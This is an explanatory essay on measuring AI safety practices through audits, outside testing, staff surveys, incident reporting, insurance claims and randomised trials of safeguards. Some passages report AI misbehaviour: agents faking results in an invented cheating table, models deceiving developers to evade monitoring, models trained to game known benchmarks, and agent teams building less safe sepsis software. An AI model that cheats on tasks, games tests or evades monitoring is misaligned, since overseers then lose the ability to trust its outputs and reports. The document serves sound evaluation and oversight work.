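The audit experiment in Gujarat suggests checking evaluators' work as well as choosing honest evaluators. A central fund could pay them, so that no developer decided their income. A second team could repeat a randomly chosen part of their work without warning. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few organisations have the skills and some already know one company's systems far better than another's.

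The shortage of qualified people is also the main obstacle. Putting teams of six in all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would require 54 people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the staff who build them, and developers want to hire the same people. Examining several companies at once in less depth would require fewer people. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of this kind, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot covered one month and assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies.

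Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection. She thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role, but worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Accountants have settled rules for checking a balance sheet, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers also don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. Until they do, two competent evaluators could study the same company and reach different verdicts, and readers would need to see the evidence to choose between them. If Cotra is right, redactions do more harm here than they would in an ordinary financial audit.

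### Testing the models from outside

Outsiders need no company's permission to test models that are on sale. A tester could give AI agents from several developers the same tasks and count how often they cheat, for instance by faking a result. This invented example sets such counts beside a score out of 100 for each developer's safety practices:

| Developer | Score for practices | Model tested | Runs in which it cheated |
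|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | A's only model | 5% |
| B | 70 | B's only model | 2% |
| C | 60 | C's large model | 10% |
| C | 60 | C's small model | 60% |
| D | 20 | D's only model | 50% |

The counts don't depend on an executive's memory or honesty, and every model faces the same tasks. If the large model represents company C, the correlation between practice scores and cheating across the four companies is −0.97. That would just pass the usual test of statistical significance, and a reader might conclude from it that companies with better safety practices build more honest models.

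When the small model represents C, the correlation weakens to −0.67, which is far from significant for four companies. When the large model represents C but D is excluded, it is −0.62. A result that changes this much when one model is swapped or one company is removed can't support a conclusion about practices.

C's two models also illustrate why testing models doesn't test practices. Both fall under the same safety framework and leadership, yet one cheats six times as often as the other. The difference might come from how C trained each model, or from their size or age. A customer can use the test to decide which model to avoid for a delicate task, but not to learn which of C's safeguards, if any, made the large model behave better.

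Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test without making it more trustworthy elsewhere. Cotra raises this problem with the alignment benchmarks that companies publish. An outside tester could reduce the problem by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly. But an outside test covers only the models a company releases, and some of the risks METR studies come from models that developers use internally.

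### What staff can report

Employees see practices that outside tests miss, and a large developer has enough employees for useful statistics. An independent body could ask 400 randomly chosen staff whether their team had shortened a safety test in the past six months to meet a release date. If 20% said yes, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. A rise to 30% the following year would be too large to attribute to chance. Comparing a company with its own past avoids the problem of having only ten companies to compare.

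Employees have reasons to protect the company's reputation and their own jobs, so someone outside the company would have to run the survey and keep the answers from managers. The survey would be most useful for showing evaluators with access to the company where to look. If staff on one team reported many shortened tests, the evaluators could check the test records for that team's last three releases. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to interview staff, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors provide for discussions with employees.

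Some facts reach outsiders only if someone inside the company speaks up. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who noticed a danger might not qualify. The act also requires large developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. The European Union's general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

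Whistleblower reports are more useful as leads to investigate than as measurements of a company's safety. Ten complaints at one developer and none at another could mean that the first is more dangerous, or that its staff have more trust in the reporting channel.

### Incidents that developers must report

California and the EU also require developers to report incidents themselves. California's law gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that developers can sign sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

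A legal duty to report is better than a voluntary questionnaire because a false answer can lead to a fine. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and the EU can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. But as with the contractors' injury logs, regulators would need to check the reports against other evidence, such as transcripts or the findings of embedded evaluators.

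The definitions leave out many near misses. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access would probably not have qualified, although researchers could learn most from events of this kind.

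Researchers will also see little of what California collects. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous, combined information, once a year from 2027. This protects trade secrets and may encourage companies to be frank, but nobody outside the government will be able to connect an incident with the practices of the company that had it. The state could give approved researchers confidential access to the individual reports, and ask developers to include near misses and the number of transcripts they searched.

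## Gathering credible evidence about organisations that deploy AI

Thousands of organisations use AI that others built, so researchers can study many more deployers than frontier developers. With 5,000 companies, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±0.03. The consultancy could keep its questionnaire about safeguards if it stopped asking the same executives about incidents. It could instead get incident data from companies' own logs, databases of news reports, legally required reports or insurance claims, though each source misses different failures.

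### Logs and news reports

The insurer's logs can show which claim an AI agent paid, what it had read beforehand and who approved the payment. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, points out that agents often fail silently. An agent can produce plausible but wrong output while appearing to work normally. The log will then include the wrong payment, but nobody will have marked it as a failure. To compare companies fairly, researchers would have to recheck a random sample of transactions at each one by the same rules, and few companies would give them access.

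The best-known public source is the AI Incident Database, which McGregor began in 2018 on the model of aviation, which became safer by collecting reports of its failures. He says similar collections are lacking elsewhere because companies fear lawsuits and governments find it politically hard to gather evidence that could make powerful companies liable. He suggests that governments start with security incidents, which they already know how to handle. In June 2026 members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define kinds of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting.

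For now, the database relies on reports from the public and the press. A wrong payment by an obscure insurer won't make the news, but the same mistake by a famous company's chatbot might. If famous companies also have more safeguards, a researcher who matched the 5,000 questionnaires to the database could find that companies with more safeguards have more recorded incidents.

Press attention also changes over time. Incidents in the database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while companies' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by about 91%. Trout and colleagues see this and similar ratios as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable. But they also suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported as AI becomes routine, so safety may have improved less than the 91% fall implies.

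News reports also contain little information about safeguards. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, gathered 9,705 entries from three public collections and classified how companies and others had responded in 6,893 of them. They caution that a reported response may be only a promise, and that their data can't show whether anyone kept the promise or whether the response worked.

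### Reports that the law requires

A legal duty to report could cover companies that never make the news. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that, as of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. California's duty applies to frontier developers, not to companies that use their models, such as insurers. The EU's AI Act covers serious incidents in high-risk deployments, but only regulators will see much of the data. Some industries, such as self-driving cars, have their own reporting rules.

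Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven dimensions on which the systems differ. The last column below gives the choice that would best suit a study of AI safeguards.

| Dimension | Options | Best for studying safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, companies, employees, outsiders, governments | Several kinds of reporter, so that no company controls its own count |
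| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, recorded separately |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses as well as harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory, because volunteers may be unusual |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Audits of a random sample |

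One system could hardly offer all of this. People report less frankly to an agency that can fine them, but regulators usually run the mandatory systems. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, and suggested that a country may need more than one system.

They consider the Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for voluntary reports. NASA, which runs it, doesn't regulate airlines, so it can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. For testing safeguards, though, a confidential system would be better than an anonymous one, because a trusted body could match incidents to questionnaires and then remove the names. That body would still have to check some companies' records, since the contractors described earlier left many injuries out of legally required logs.

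### What cyber insurers learned from claims

A company has a reason to report an insured loss, because it won't be paid otherwise. Its insurer or broker may also have its answers to a questionnaire about its safeguards. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, combined the two kinds of record in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. It compared clients' answers about their security with a year of American cyber claims, including notices of events that caused no insured loss. For each security control, it divided the claim rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it.

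| Control | Companies that said they had it | Ratio of claim rates |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 |
| Fake phishing emails to test staff at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |

The figure for hardening depends on the 4% of companies that lacked it. Suppose the study had covered 1,000 companies, and 5 of the 40 without hardening made a claim, compared with 22 of the other 960. The ratio of the two claim rates would be about 5.5. If two of those five companies had happened not to make a claim, it would be 3.3.

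Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which makes users confirm their identity in a second way, did surprisingly badly. Companies that required it for administrators had slightly more claims than those that didn't, and even a company with all three of the MFA rules in the questionnaire had a ratio of only 1.44. Yet a study of Microsoft accounts found that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies that link security controls to outcomes, suggests that companies may apply MFA inconsistently, or that Marsh McLennan's larger clients face more capable attackers. The review concludes that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has it, which would limit what tick-box surveys can show.

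Confounders are a problem here too, because Marsh McLennan examined each control in isolation. In another study in the review, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't obviously help a company recover, so companies that use it are probably better prepared in other ways. Exposure can also matter far more than controls. Among companies that host websites, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Tens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

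A newer analysis of the same kind found smaller differences. In Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies that rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event (a ratio of 1.15). Rehearsals may stop an intrusion from becoming a claim, but they do little to keep intruders out, so part of the 13% probably reflects other strengths. Marsh itself says planning encourages better security elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that MFA has become so common that having it no longer distinguishes companies well, and that what matters is how widely and strongly a company applies it.

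### Why applicants misstate their controls

Claims give these studies an independent outcome, but the companies still describe their own controls and have a financial stake in what they say. In 2022 the president of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, signed a statement about its use of MFA when it applied for cyber insurance. The insurer, Travelers, later told a court that the company wasn't using MFA as stated and that Travelers would not have issued the policy had it known (*Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, Insurance Journal, 2022). The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy from its first day, which left the company with no cover (Insurance Journal, 2022).

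Applicants also make honest mistakes, and insurers don't always look for them. In *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), an underwriter described checks that covered only whether a client had changed its business or made a claim in the past year. Checking every client's security in advance may not be worth the cost. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), which models an insurer that audits clients only after a claim, puts the median loss from a data breach at $170,000 and the yearly frequency at about 1.5% for information firms. If every breach cost the median amount, the expected loss would be $2,550 a year, and a thorough audit could easily cost more.

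If an insurer audits only the companies that make an insurance claim, it can make its records misleading for research. Suppose 1,000 companies all say they use multi-factor authentication (MFA), 300 of them wrongly, and MFA makes no difference. Twenty companies make a claim, including six that lack MFA. The insurer investigates those 20 and corrects its records. All six companies now recorded as lacking MFA made a claim, compared with only 14 of the 994 recorded as having it, so MFA appears to give almost perfect protection. Researchers should therefore use the answers that companies gave before any claim, and audit a random sample of all clients to find out how often the answers are wrong.

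Outsiders can measure some controls without asking the company. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re used scans of companies' internet-facing systems, and found that the fifth of companies with the worst results were almost seven times more likely to make a claim than the fifth with the best (Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024)). Questionnaires cover a company's whole network, but scans produce better data about the part they reach. An outsider could similarly test the insurer's public chatbot, but couldn't tell whether anyone reads the alerts from its claims system.

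### Whether AI insurers do the same

AI insurers have too few identifiable claims to repeat this work on a useful scale. Most AI losses still fall under cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI, so insurers can't easily tell which claims AI caused. Many insurers are now adding clauses that exclude AI, and a few sell AI-specific policies with limits of up to $50 million. The exclusions will also distort claims data, because they would reduce AI claims even if AI failed just as often.

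Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for insurers, say that applicants often answer questionnaires incorrectly. They want insurers to rely more on regular tests of the AI system itself, including deliberate attempts to break it, and to use the scores when setting prices. These tests examine the current model, while claims from two years ago mostly concern models that companies have since replaced. But insurers don't yet know how well the scores predict losses. To find out, they will need to store each client's scores and questionnaire answers from before the policy began and compare both with later claims.

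### Choosing by lot who gets a safeguard

Even a complete and accurate record of outcomes would not show whether the safeguard or something else about the company prevented the failures. The most reliable way to find out is to assign the safeguard at random, as California did with some of its safety inspections. Companies can often do this more easily than regulators because they can switch a safeguard on for some tasks and not for others.

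Suppose the insurer's AI agents make a serious mistake in 2% of tasks, and a new automatic check is supposed to reduce this to 1%. The usual formula for the number of tasks in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference between them. Rounding up to 2,400 allows for a few unusable records. The insurer should then expect about 48 mistakes without the check and 24 with it.

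The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the insurer assigns whole teams, tasks from the same team will tend to go well or badly together, because the team shares a manager, a type of claim and a set of instructions for its agents. Suppose the teams' underlying mistake rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The intraclass correlation, here the share of variation that comes from differences between teams, is then about 0.01. It increases the required number of tasks by a factor called the design effect:

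design effect = 1 + (tasks per team − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 100 tasks per team, this is 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about 2, so the insurer needs 4,800 tasks from 48 teams in each group. With only 24 teams per group, it would have about an even chance of detecting the effect. Collecting more tasks from the same teams helps, but it is inefficient. With 100 tasks each, 24 teams provide about as much information as 1,200 independent tasks. With 1,000 tasks each, they provide about as much as 2,200, which is almost enough. However, the insurer would have to check ten times as many tasks to get less than twice the information.

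Assigning individual tasks at random within each team avoids this problem, but staff who see what the check catches may become more careful with the unchecked tasks, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

No company could test protection against a disaster by comparing tasks with and without a safeguard. If a disaster occurs once in a million tasks and the safeguard halves the risk, each group needs about 47 million tasks. Even that estimate is too low, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A flaw in one model could cause failures in both groups on the same day, so millions of tasks might amount to only a handful of independent events.

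### When everyone will get it, or nobody has to

Managers who don't want to withhold a safeguard can still randomise the order in which people receive it. Suppose the insurer has 40 claims offices, each with a 2.2% mistake rate, and introduces the check in ten of them each quarter. In the second quarter, the rate falls to 1.2% in the first ten offices and to 1.7% in the 30 still waiting, which improved because the supplier released a better model. The check accounts for only half a percentage point of the improvement in the first ten offices, but managers who only compared those offices with the previous quarter would attribute the full point to it. The order has to be random because managers would otherwise tend to start with the offices that had just had a bad quarter, and many of those would have improved anyway.

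Insurers and regulators often can't impose a safeguard, but they can encourage randomly chosen companies to adopt it. An insurer might offer free installation of monitoring to a random half of its clients. The offer serves as an instrumental variable, as the software supplier's default setting did in the earlier example. If 60% of the clients who receive the offer end up with monitoring, compared with 30% of the others, dividing the difference in average claims between the two groups by 0.30 gives the average effect of monitoring on the clients who adopted it because of the offer.

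This design needs a large sample because some clients won't do as the lot decided. If monitoring lowers a client's chance of a claim from 5% to 3%, the two halves will differ by only 0.6 percentage points, and the insurer will need about 17,000 clients in each half. If every client did as the lot decided, 1,500 in each half would be enough.

### Planted faults

Random assignment doesn't remove detection bias when the safeguard is monitoring, because the monitored group will find more of its mistakes. The insurer can correct for this by planting 200 incorrect claims decisions in each group, without telling the staff which they are, and removing them before they reach a customer.

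| | With monitoring | Without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes caught | 150 of 200 (75%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Real mistakes found | 18 | 12 |
| Estimated real mistakes | 18 ÷ 0.75 = 24 | 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48 |

In the raw counts, monitoring appears to increase mistakes by half, but in the corrected counts it appears to halve them. The correction works only if planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones. A payment with an extra zero is easier to notice than a plausible misreading of a policy, so the insurer should base its planted mistakes on a range of past failures.

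In a related method called chaos testing, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. Trout and colleagues suggest corrupting the output of one AI agent and watching whether the other agents contain the error or spread it. A few hours of this testing could show an insurer more about a client's safeguards than the client's answer to a survey question such as "Do you have fallback procedures?"

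### A direct test of safeguards for AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several safeguards on teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because even a flawless program that caught 95% of cases would have cost about $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured their choice by counting how many sepsis cases the finished software caught among 100 test patients.

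A team of AI agents, with one project manager and eight programmers, usually produced software that was less safe than what one agent produced alone. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The researchers then changed how the team worked, running each version about 30 times with each of five models. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The table compares four other versions with the ordinary team, averaged across the models.

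| Change to the team | Extra share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification from the project manager | 15 points |
| One agent in charge of safety, with power to change anyone's work | 26 points |
| Safety specification and safety lead together | 32 points |

The researchers also had an AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole system, noticed harm or tried to fix it. These behaviours accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit. In ordinary teams, agents tended to stick to their own part of the work and leave problems in other parts to their teammates. The written specification hardly affected these behaviours, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it simply made the agents more cautious.

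A survey would probably not have shown this. A company whose agents check each other's work could truthfully report that it uses review, even though review was among the changes that did not reliably help. Because the researchers decided how each team worked, good management or light use of AI can't explain the results.

The results may not apply to every company, because all the models were Anthropic's and the researchers designed the tasks to make safety and cost conflict. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller, and with one model even the combined change only partly closed the gap. Thirty runs can reveal a 30-point difference but not a fall in mistakes from 2% to 1%. A company could cheaply repeat the experiment on copies of its own work before trying a safety lead on real customers' claims.

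### Where surveys still earn their place

Surveys can help researchers decide what to test and where. In Marsh McLennan's sample, 96% of companies said they already had hardening, so a trial of it would have had few companies to recruit. A survey of adoption can identify safeguards that enough companies lack for a trial, and the checkable questions described earlier would make its answers more reliable.

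People who work with AI can also suggest what is worth testing. The developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed and surveyed complained most about a lack of concrete guidance. A company could give a random half of its teams a short checklist for choosing a model, and test whether those teams' software fails less often than the others'. Interviews can produce good ideas like this even when few people agree to take part. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and interviewed 13, a group too small and self-selected for reliably estimating how many developers test their models.

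After a trial, a survey can help explain the result. If monitoring made no difference to the insurer's mistakes, the researchers could ask staff in the monitored teams how they had handled the last alert they received. If staff had acted on it, the insurer would have reason to look for a better monitoring system, but if they had muted the alerts, that would suggest the current system hadn't yet had a fair test.
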